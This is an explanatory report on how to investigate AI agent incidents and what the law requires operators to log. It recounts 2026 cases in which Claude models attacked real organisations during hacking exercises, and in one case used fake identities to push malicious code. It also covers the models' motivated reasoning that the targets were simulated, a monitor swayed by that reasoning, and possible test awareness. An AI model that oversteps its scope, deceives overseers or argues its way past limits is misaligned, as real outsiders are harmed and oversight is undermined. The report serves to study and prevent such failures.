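An investigator can recover the activations from every step of a model's writing with a single pass over the finished text, without repeating each step. This works because, in most language models, the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) used this method to recover activations from before, during and after models' saved reasoning. The pass is also faster than the original run, since models often process text three to five times as fast as they generate it, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

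Storage costs explain why it makes sense to recompute activations instead of saving them. Take a model with 80 layers that represents each token as 8,192 numbers in each layer, at two bytes per number. Keeping one set of numbers per layer takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 megabytes for every token. For a run of a million tokens, that is 1.3 terabytes. The tokens themselves need about four bytes each, or 4 megabytes in total, which is less than 1/300,000 as much.

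The weights of a model this size take up roughly 140 gigabytes, but one copy works for every run. The activations from about 107,000 tokens would take up more space than the weights.

Even 1.3 megabytes per token leaves out much of what researchers may want. For example, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) examines a different set of activations, with 27,648 numbers per token in a layer. Its software kept only running totals and discarded the values for individual tokens. Recomputing activations lets an investigator choose which ones to examine after the incident, so the operator doesn't have to guess in advance which ones to store.

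Replaying a run takes more than one pass if its context changed along the way. In the earlier example of a warning lost to compaction, the investigator would run the model once over the text from before the compaction, and once over the summary and everything after it. The investigator would also need another pass for each time the software cleared old tool results.

### When the recomputed values are wrong

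Recomputed activations will seldom match the originals exactly. When Qin and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with vLLM's standard settings, the scores recomputed from the finished text were identical to those from when the model generated it at only 53 of 384 positions. The differences are usually small. If they weren't, far fewer than 98% of tokens would have matched in Karvonen and colleagues' tests. The differences could be larger in "mixture of experts" models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, because the other requests in a batch can affect which parts are used.

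An investigator can deal with this by repeating the calculation with different batch sizes and chips and relying only on findings that hold up each time. A clear signal that lasts for hundreds of tokens will probably appear in every repetition, but a faint one at a single token may not.

Replaying a run with the wrong text is a more serious error. The software adds markers and standard text around the messages before the model reads them, and a saved conversation often lacks these additions. Cooper and colleagues found that the software for one Llama model inserted the current date into the prompt. When tests ran past midnight, the new date alone changed the output for up to about 38% of prompts, and the change looked like a difference between chips.

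For one of its models, *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness* restores the original markers and earlier reasoning, then chooses the version whose token count matches the recorded count. This check is good but could miss a wrong date, because "3 March" and "4 March" probably contain the same number of tokens. Operators should save the exact tokens, since text alone can be ambiguous. A model sometimes writes a word as different tokens from the ones the software would produce by splitting it again.

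For most commercial models, the operator doesn't have all the tokens because the provider withholds the chain of thought. If an investigator substitutes a summary of it, the recomputed internal state will be the one produced by different text. Only the provider can recompute the original state correctly, and only if it kept the reasoning or can decrypt the customer's copy.

A faithful replay also requires the software that was running at the time. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the most likely tokens from being selected. If the invoice agent had made its payment during that period, a rerun on repaired software could make the payment look like a fluke even though the fault had caused it.

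### Whether the model still exists

Pan, in *Reproducing an AI Decision Eighteen Months Later*, estimates that providers typically support a hosted model for 12 to 18 months before starting to withdraw it, and a customer may complain or sue later than that. The operator's log may also not identify the model, because some model names are aliases that the provider can redirect to a newer version.

A provider can retire a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also hopes to make past models available again, according to *Model deprecations*, its current list of retired models. For now, outside researchers lose access to a model when it is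 retired.

The commitment may not cover every model that causes an incident. One of Anthropic's break-ins involved a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.6, and it's unclear whether Anthropic must keep such versions. The commitment is to preserve weights, but a faithful rerun may also need the old software.

OpenAI publishes the dates on which its models will stop accepting requests through the standard interface, but a customer can't tell from these dates whether OpenAI will keep the weights. When Anthropic announced its policy of preserving weights, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that it went beyond anything he had seen from other AI labs. Keeping the weights doesn't guarantee that anyone can use them, as METR found with the model that OpenAI had encrypted. A company that suspects an incident should ask its provider at once to preserve the exact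 model version and the software that ran it.

Most operators don't have the model's weights. If the invoice agent runs on a model that anyone can download, the company can recompute the activations itself, but if it runs on Claude or GPT, the company depends on the provider to do this, and the provider may be partly to blame for the payment.

*REVEAL* (2026) describes a partial substitute: giving the recorded text to a different model and examining that model's activations. This could show that the supplier's warning was clear enough for some model to detect, but not that the agent's model detected it.

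### Systems that cannot be reset

To find out what an agent would have done next, an investigator has to let it run past the recorded steps. The agent then needs responses from outside systems, but the bank will not restore its accounts to their 3 March state for an experiment, and the fraudster's website may be gone.

Investigators therefore simulate these systems. Anthropic had a Claude model invent the tool results in its longer reruns, and warns that these could not perfectly reproduce the original environment. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also experimented on simulated copies of the original test, since a rerun on real systems could have let the model attack the same people again.

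A restored system can also differ from the original without anyone noticing. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, gives the example of a changed configuration file that leaves the screen looking the same. If an agent behaves differently in the restored system, the investigator should check for such differences before attributing the behavior to chance.

Recomputing activations avoids this problem, because the model only reads text that is already in the record. The bank's original reply is among the recorded tokens, so the bank doesn't have to answer again. This works only if the operator saved the reply in full.

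## Can an investigation establish what the model believed?

An investigator who can rerun a model and recompute its activations may still be unable to tell what the model believed. Anthropic had this problem with its own models in 2026. Its researchers had the full chain of thought and could freely run and edit the models' transcripts, but they sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

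In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. It said the models appeared to have done so because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that claim as too strong (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). It had based the claim on the models' own reasoning, in which they regularly called the real internet a simulation. Anthropic now thinks this reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion let the model carry on.

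What the model believed affects what needs fixing. If it attacked a real company because it mistook the company for part of an exercise, isolating the exercises properly would solve most of the problem. If it partly suspected the company was real and carried on anyway, it might be just as reckless in ordinary work.

### Four incidents and a very large search

In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a secret piece of text. The prompts said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. None of the prompts said which systems were off limits.

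| Model | What it did | What its reasoning called the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Attacked its target's network neighbours after the target shut down, and got into one | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
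| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one, and altered user records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's machine after it broke its own target and failed to abort the task | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought the model could have reached the internet. An AI agent helped with that search and missed a set of transcripts. The fourth incident turned up in August, when staff were collecting transcripts for METR to review. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

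Finding all four incidents again is only modest evidence that the search is thorough. A search that catches half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and these four may have been easier to spot than others.

### Reading the chain of thought

Anthropic's main method was to read what each model wrote before each action. For Mythos 5, this text supports the July explanation. Before 72% of its actions, the model described the latest tool result as part of the simulation. Before another 27%, it did not address whether the result was real or simulated. It clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet before only three actions, about 1%. Before one action, it wrote that a website's defences against bots seemed real, but before the next, it wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

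The weight a chain of thought deserves as evidence depends on how faithfully it reports the reasoning behind an action. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. METR ran a similar test that year with hints so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. In that test, the reasoning nearly always revealed the hint.

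The two results are compatible. If a model has to write something down to use it, the chain of thought will usually show it, but a slight preference for one conclusion can affect the model without being written down. An investigator can therefore expect the chain of thought to show the plan of a long attack, but should trust it less about why the model found the plan acceptable.

Anthropic cites tests from 2026 in which models did not put everything they were thinking into words. It also tested whether one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when the transcript included the chain of thought, and about 50% when it didn't. The monitor had also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Investigators who use AI to read transcripts could run the same comparison, since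 a large gap suggests that the agent's account of events is influencing the AI's review.

An omission from a model's reasoning is also ambiguous. After an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Järviniemi and colleagues put several models back into a simulation of it. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs where the model attacked. In the rest of those runs, the model may never have considered the harm, or it may have considered it without writing it down.

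Summaries of reasoning are even worse evidence. In the same replications, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts with summarised reasoning contained refusals to continue. The researchers think these came from the separate model that writes the summaries. An investigator who has only the summary could mistake such a refusal for the agent's own doubts.

### The same evidence out of context

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet at all by showing each tool result from the incident, on its own, to a separate instance of the model. These instances judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had said so about 1% of the time.

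The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The separate instances had to answer the question, whereas the original model could ignore it and often did. The original model had also been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to doubt the first signs of a real network.

But that reason should have weakened as realistic results accumulated. Suppose an agent initially gives a 1% chance that its network is real, and each realistic result is twice as likely on a real network as on a fake one. The first result raises the chance to about 2%, and the seventh raises it to about 56%. The true rise would be slower because the results are not independent. A simulation good enough to fake one website could probably fake the next. Even so, over more than 1,800 actions, an agent that weighed this evidence fairly would have become less sure that it was in a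 simulation. For most of the run, Mythos 5's answers to questions instead expressed increasing confidence that it was in one.

The gap was smaller for the internal research model. It used about 50,000 tokens considering and testing whether its internet was real. Separate instances judged 66% of the resulting evidence to be a sign of a real network, while the model judged 31% that way in its original reasoning. Some of the evidence did point to a simulation, such as implausibly fast replies. When Anthropic replayed this stretch, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation, so its mistake was typical.

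### Asking the model partway through

Anthropic also cut off the Mythos 5 transcript at many points, inserted a question from a human about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and sampled the model's answers. The share of answers that acknowledged real effects changed a lot during the run.

| Point in the run | Answers acknowledging real-world effects |
|---|---|
| Just after it committed to publishing the package, at about action 70 | Peak of about 88% |
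| Until about action 170 | About 60% |
| From action 250 to the first compaction, at about action 870 | Roughly 5% to 25% |
| From then to the second compaction, including publication | Near zero |
| After the second compaction, at about action 1,690 | About 40%, settling near 30% |

Of all the figures, the early peak counts most against the July explanation. It suggests that the model could detect the risk when it chose the plan, but stopped detecting it while carrying the plan out.

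The jump at the second compaction is harder to interpret, because nothing outside the model had changed. Perhaps the summary left out many pages in which the model had insisted that everything was fake. But the first compaction had the opposite effect, so compaction does not always restore doubt. An investigator who questioned the model at action 1,400 would have reported that it firmly believed it was in a simulation, and one who questioned it at action 1,700 would have reported that it was considerably uncertain.

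The wording of the question mattered too. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%, still a minority. Anthropic thinks this suggests that the model plays down such concerns when it talks to people. The model may also have taken the promise of privacy as a hint that there was something to confess.

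When the model admitted a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1% or 2% without any new evidence.

Leading questions can also influence a model's answers. Anthropic told the internal research model that it had accepted evidence of a simulation and explained away evidence against it, then asked whether that was biased. The model conceded at least part of the accusation in every answer, and in 28% of them it also concluded that the environment was real. In some of these answers, the model may just have been agreeing with its questioner. Investigators could measure that effect by making the same accusation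 to a model that had weighed the evidence fairly.

When asked whether the company was real, Opus 4.7 said yes 89% of the time, so its belief on that point seems fairly secure. Its answers about whether it had permission to access the system were less steady. It said yes 75% of the time, but when Anthropic asked who exactly had given that permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none.

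### Changing the text and watching what happens

Investigators can test whether a belief influenced a model's action by editing the transcript and rerunning the model from it, a method researchers call resampling. Reading the transcript or questioning the model cannot test this directly.

Anthropic added signs that the server was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, and restarted Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the package. The share of runs in which it wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took the unsanctioned action in about 45% of runs. At an earlier point in the run, the action rate stayed between 74% and 89% whatever the evidence.

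By itself, this does not prove that the model knew the truth. "This might be real" can mean a 5% chance, so a model could write it and still think a simulation much more likely. It does show that the model was willing to take that chance when any harm would fall on outsiders.

The model never published the package by the original route after reading a single line in a tool result that said the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. In 22% of runs, though, it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. Telling the model plainly that the host was real could therefore stop the plan, even though strong hints could not.

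A reminder of the exercise's limits also worked, but less often as the model continued its activity. Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. When this message was the last thing in the context, the model stopped 90% of the time. The rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, and to 40% after three turns. The reminder was still in the context in every case, so an investigator cannot assume that an instruction had its full effect just because the model had read it.

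The other two models responded to different edits:

- The internal research model stopped attacking in all reruns where Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and in none where the statement said it was simulated. A neutral opening produced 14%.
- Opus 4.7 took action against the real company in about 69% of reruns. A record showing that the company had existed for years left this at 67%. A banner forbidding access cut it to 23%, mostly harmless browsing, and a message from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero.

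For Opus 4.7, the results of the edits are consistent with the model's answers. The model already thought the company was real, so more evidence of that had no effect, but evidence about permission did have an effect.

Resampling has another weakness besides simulated tool results. Each rerun kept the earlier part of the transcript, so a model may have continued to misbehave partly because it had already started. Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, on the grounds that researchers have more experience interpreting them. For incident work, it seems better to trust resampling more than either. An edit that stops an action is informative even if the model is lying or has no insight into its own reasons, and comparisons between edited and unedited runs depend less on how strictly an AI grader scores the results.

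### Looking inside the model

Activations might reveal a doubt that doesn't appear in the model's output. Anthropic used two tools to interpret them. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word, such as "perhaps". Natural language autoencoders produce a paragraph describing what an activation seems to represent.

The lens detected signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of tokens in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. The second tool examined 234 actions in which the model's reasoning mentioned the simulation. For 44 of them (19%), the tool's descriptions included a claim that something was real, although the surrounding text contained no such claim.

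Anthropic rightly calls this weak evidence. Natural language autoencoders can produce false descriptions. The 19% has no control figure, so it is unclear how often the tool would describe things as real when a model was in an actual simulation. The model was also handling real web pages, so a description such as "a real checkout page loaded" may mean that the page worked properly, rather than reflect any view about whether the internet was real.

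The tool also described some of the model's answers as "building a justification for continuing". Such signals were stable in 103 of 2,430 answers that denied any harm, or about 4%. Anthropic points out that the model was in fact writing an argument that it could continue, so the tool may only have been describing the text. A comparison within the internal research model's answers slightly supports the more suspicious reading. The signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but then carried on, and it did not appear reliably in any answer where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

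### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

A second investigation tested many of the same ideas on another incident. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in ten of those runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

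Unlike Anthropic, AISI had left internet access on deliberately. After the two organisations shared findings, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and AISI's technical report both came out on 23 October.

AISI's researchers restarted the model from the compaction summary written just before it submitted the malicious code. The original summary called the real developers "personas", so the model received its own earlier guess as established fact. An investigator should check for this in any long run, because the summary may be where a false belief became fixed. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such wording with neutral terms in all their experiments. This made the test of the model stricter, but the experiments therefore cannot show how much the original wording contributed.

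The researchers then added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer had no real connection to the exercise and that an attack would affect real people. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. Preparing an attack without carrying it out also counted as continuing.

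Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. A small change in the question can therefore determine whether a model appears to have acted against its beliefs.

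When Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer was fake, its arguments were often bad. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12%, it cited network dates in 2026, though that was the correct year. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found that all of them supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning".

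The one-sidedness of the invalid arguments is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments were always likely to point towards "simulated". Two other findings are more persuasive. Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. As its attack went on, it also said more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the new evidence did not support this. An AI grader judged that the tool results counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and supported a link in one.

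### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic and AISI both found that Anthropic's later models misbehaved less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested.

| Test | What it counted | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
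|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's simulated exercises | Runs with any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| AISI's 100 simulated scenarios | Runs that tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% | 1% | 0.3% |

The rates are not comparable between rows, because Anthropic counted more kinds of conduct and its automated auditor actively tried to provoke them.

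Anthropic's best evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning comes from an experiment with two versions of Mythos 5 trained from the same partly trained model. One version received more exercises designed to teach the model its limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded only giving up. That version averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Anthropic now thinks it was a mistake to leave such exercises out of the released version.

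AISI's evidence for test awareness comes from the models' reasoning. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment was being tested in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute all of the improvement to training.

Both explanations could be right. Anthropic's experiment does not rule out AISI's, because the extra exercises may also have taught the model to recognise tests. It would help to know how often each version of the model suspected a test. Suspicion may make a model more likely to attack if it believes nothing around it is real, or less likely if it believes its conduct is being judged. In a simulated test, a model that says it is in a simulation is correct, so it is hard to tell whether bias or good inference led it to say so.

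Models sometimes say "this is a simulation" when they are doing real work. AISI's report cites an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model indicated that it was in a simulation during real internal work. This is rare, but it means an investigator cannot treat the statement in a transcript as proof that the model had good grounds for making it.

### Is there a belief to find?

On one view, a belief is a real state of the model that each method measures imperfectly. Evidence from the model's writing, its answers to questions, the edits that change its behaviour and its activations should then roughly agree, and better methods should reduce any disagreement. Opus 4.7's belief that its target was a real company fits this view well, because it appeared in the model's reasoning, persisted under questioning and predicted which edits would change the model's behaviour.

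On the other view, there may be no single belief behind the answers. A model computes each answer from its input, which includes the question. The question "Could this affect real people?" never appeared in the run in which the model published the package, so an answer to it describes a slightly different situation from the one in which the model acted. Mythos 5's statements about the simulation seem to fit this view better.

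| Finding about Mythos 5 | If it believed the internet was simulated | If it knew the internet was real |
|---|---|---|
| Its reasoning kept calling the internet simulated | Expected | Expected only if it hid its view in its own reasoning |
| Hints of realism changed its words but not its actions | Surprising, unless its doubts stayed small | Expected |
| One plain statement stopped the original plan | Expected | Surprising |
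| It admitted more when told the question was private | Surprising | Expected, though it still mostly denied harm |
| Its answers changed after compaction | Surprising | Surprising |

The model may never have settled whether the internet was real, because settling it might have meant stopping. This explanation fits better than the two simpler ones, neither of which fits every row. Anthropic found five places where the model noted that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real, although none came while it was considering a harmful action. The model also never tested the question systematically.

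Supporters of the first view can reply that people also contradict themselves under questioning, and nobody concludes that people have no beliefs. Beliefs can be weak or change during a run. This is a fair reply to some of the variation, such as the early decline in admissions, but it is less convincing when answers change because of a promise of privacy or a shorter summary while the evidence about the world stays the same.

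An investigator can probably choose between the views one proposition at a time. They can ask about the same fact in several wordings, at several points in the run, and with and without a promise of privacy, then edit the transcript to see whether the model's behaviour responds as it would if the model held the belief. If the results agree, "the model believed it" is a reasonable summary. If they don't, asking more questions will mostly add more answers without showing which to accept.

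Under the first view, investigators can write a finding such as "The model believed the target was simulated until it recognised the company's name", with a stated level of confidence. The natural remedy is to give the model better information, such as clear labels on what is real. Under the second view, they should write a conditional finding, such as "Given this context, the model went ahead in 45% of reruns. Stronger hints that the target was real did not change that rate, but saying so plainly did." The remedy then has to work even when the model is uncertain or wrong, so it would include blocking the action outright and training the model to stop when outsiders might be at risk.

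Some findings hold on either view. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its network was real, could recognise that evidence in isolation, and never checked whether the network was real. Anthropic calls the model's assessment of the situation negligent as well as biased. That finding resembles the concept of "reason to know" in commercial law.

The same approach would work for the invoice agent. Suppose the supplier's warning was in context when the agent paid, and the agent called it a probable hoax in its reasoning. The investigator could show the warning alone to a fresh instance of the model, rerun the payment with the warning moved to the end of the context, and rerun it again with a plain statement from the manager that the invoice was false. If the fresh instance took the warning seriously and the agent withheld payment only in the rerun with the manager's statement, the company would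 know it needs a rule to hold any payment when a fraud warning is on file. It could adopt that rule without deciding whether the agent had really believed the warning was a hoax.

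## What must AI operators keep by law, and how does that compare with the rules for trading firms?

Experiments like these need the exact text the model received, which the law usually doesn't require the company to keep. Tax and accounting rules require the company to keep the invoice and payment record for years, but not the agent's context. If the company traded shares for clients, it would have to keep much more.

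The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to log what an AI system does, but it covers fewer agents than people might expect, and its logging duties do not apply yet.

### Which agents the AI Act covers

The logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Most of these have a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or scoring people's credit. The rest are products, or safety parts of products, that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices and lifts.

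An agent that screens job applicants is therefore high-risk, and the invoice agent is not, because paying suppliers is not on the list. Coding agents are not on it either, although they can do a lot of damage. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the internal research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face may fall outside the Act altogether.

The Act divides duties between a system's provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name, and its deployer, which uses it. A company that builds a hiring agent on someone else's model for its own use is probably both. The company that trained the model has separate duties.

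### What the logs must contain

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, help monitor it once it is on the market, and help deployers monitor how it operates. The Act sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, which database was searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result.

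For everything else, the provider decides which events are relevant. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act prescribes no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Suppose a hiring agent rejects an applicant because it read an outdated reference. One provider might log only that version 3 of the agent gave application 4471 a low score at 14:02. Another might log the whole context, including the reference. Both could argue that they had met the Act's requirement for traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", but only the second log would show what the agent had read.

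The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Neither has to keep logs outside its control. If the hiring agent runs on Claude, only Anthropic can read its full chain of thought, so the deployer has no duty to keep a readable copy. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can also override the six-month minimum. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, often for years.

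Keeping logs for six months can be too short for an agent with a memory. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the logs may expire before anyone recognises a gradually prepared attack. If an attacker plants a false note in an agent's memory in January and the agent acts on it in September, the deployer may have lawfully deleted the January logs in July. Investigators would find the false note but might not be able to trace where it came from.

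### The unfinished logging standard

Technical standards are supposed to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. The main one is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. Voting on an earlier draft closed on 11 February 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the standard had reached the final draft stage. The German standards body DIN lists it in *Artificial intelligence* as a project, not yet a published standard.

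A company that follows the international standard will not automatically satisfy the Act. The plan is for a European standard, EN 18229-1, to refer to the international one, and for authorities to presume that a provider who follows the European standard meets the matching legal requirements. The European standard is further behind, and its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out to national standards bodies for comment in May.

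VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. Under that draft, a system would log events during routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. It would record times, component identifiers and, where privacy allows, user identifiers. Most of the other items concern errors, such as error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. The draft doesn't require a fixed format, but an annex provides a sample.

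This emphasis suits software that fails visibly, but an agent can do harm without any error. When the invoice agent pays the fraudster, every tool call succeeds. A log that covers errors in detail would contain almost nothing about that payment unless the provider had also chosen to record routine reads and the text they returned.

### Reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as one where an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Illegal discrimination by the hiring agent could count as such a breach.

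The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to tell the national authority as soon as it has established that a link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely. The latest date depends on the harm, counted from when the provider or deployer became aware of the incident:

- two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several countries
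- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious incidents

The first report may be incomplete. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

The provider must also investigate. It must inform the authorities before taking any investigative step that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it doesn't need their permission. This rule protects the system more than the records, since Article 73 has no equivalent rule about logs. It also fits agents imperfectly, because an agent's memory can change every time it runs, even if no engineer touches it. Article 26 helps somewhat by requiring deployers to stop using a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

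### What applies now

The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed by purpose and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Its stated reason was that the standards and many national authorities were not ready.

The duty to report incidents under Article 73 was not postponed, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. It is therefore hard to see which provider could break the duty before December 2027.

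Many older systems will stay exempt after that. If a provider puts a hiring agent on the market before the deadline, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. Public authorities that use such systems must still comply by August 2030. Whether an agent stays exempt will largely depend on whether replacing its underlying language model counts as a significant change. It seems it should, since a new model can behave very differently inside the same software.

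Article 55 of the Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty is separate from the one in Article 73, as the European Commission (2025) noted in its draft guidance on that article. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, explains how to report under Article 55. Developers should describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs that contributed to them. They should keep incident documentation for at least five years.

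act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that if information is missing at first, the developer has to record that fact. The code thus asks for nearly everything an investigator would want, but only after an incident, when the inputs may be gone. Ezell and colleagues, who read a draft of the code, also noted that the EU had not said how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information to base it on.

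The Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office order an operator to keep all data and documents needed to assess whether the operator is complying with the Act. An operator that ignores such an order can be fined. The power mainly covers systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's own agents, so a start-up's agent built on an OpenAI model would normally remain under national supervision. An order also cannot recover logs that an operator deleted before the AI Office heard of the problem.

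### California and New York

Two American states require the developers of the largest models to report incidents, but don't require them to log what agents do. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

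The report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer could write this without keeping any transcripts. The law's five-year retention rule covers only the unredacted versions of safety documents that developers publish with redactions.

The list of incidents is also narrow. It includes theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. As far as is known, the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether California's law covered it probably depends on the deception category.

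New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep safety-test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, though this requirement applied to tests before release and not to the runs of agents in use. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law closer to California's.

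### The duties side by side

The table compares the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems with the main American and European trading rules. It omits the two state laws because almost every row would be empty for them. They set deadlines for reporting incidents but not for producing logs.

| Point | AI Act, high-risk systems | Trading rules |
|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Those the provider considers relevant to risk and monitoring | Receipt, routing, change, cancellation and filling of each order, and in some markets calls and messages |
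| Linking identifiers | None required | Order and route numbers that both sides of a handover report |
| Clock accuracy | No limit set | Within 100 microseconds to 1 second, depending on the firm and the type of trading |
| Retention | At least six months | Usually three to six years, but one year for American swap dealers' calls |
| Protection against alteration | No specific rule for logs | For American brokers, write-once storage or a full history of changes |
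| Deadline for producing records | None fixed for logs, which authorities can request | American order reports by 8 a.m. the next trading day, most other records promptly on request |
| Who may see them | Provider, deployer and authorities | Regulators, and in the EU also clients who ask for recordings of their own calls |

The last row matters to people harmed by an agent. An investor in the EU can ask for the recording of a call in which she placed an order. A job applicant rejected by an AI hiring agent can ask the employer to explain the AI system's role in the decision, but the AI Act gives her no right to see the log.

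### Orders and tool calls

Trading rules are most useful as a model where an agent sends a request to another organisation. When the invoice agent asks the bank to make a payment, the company and the bank could both record the same number for the request, as a broker and an exchange do for an order. Many payment services already accept a unique number with each request to avoid carrying it out twice. If the agent's log included that number, an investigator could match the two records without relying on either organisation's clock.

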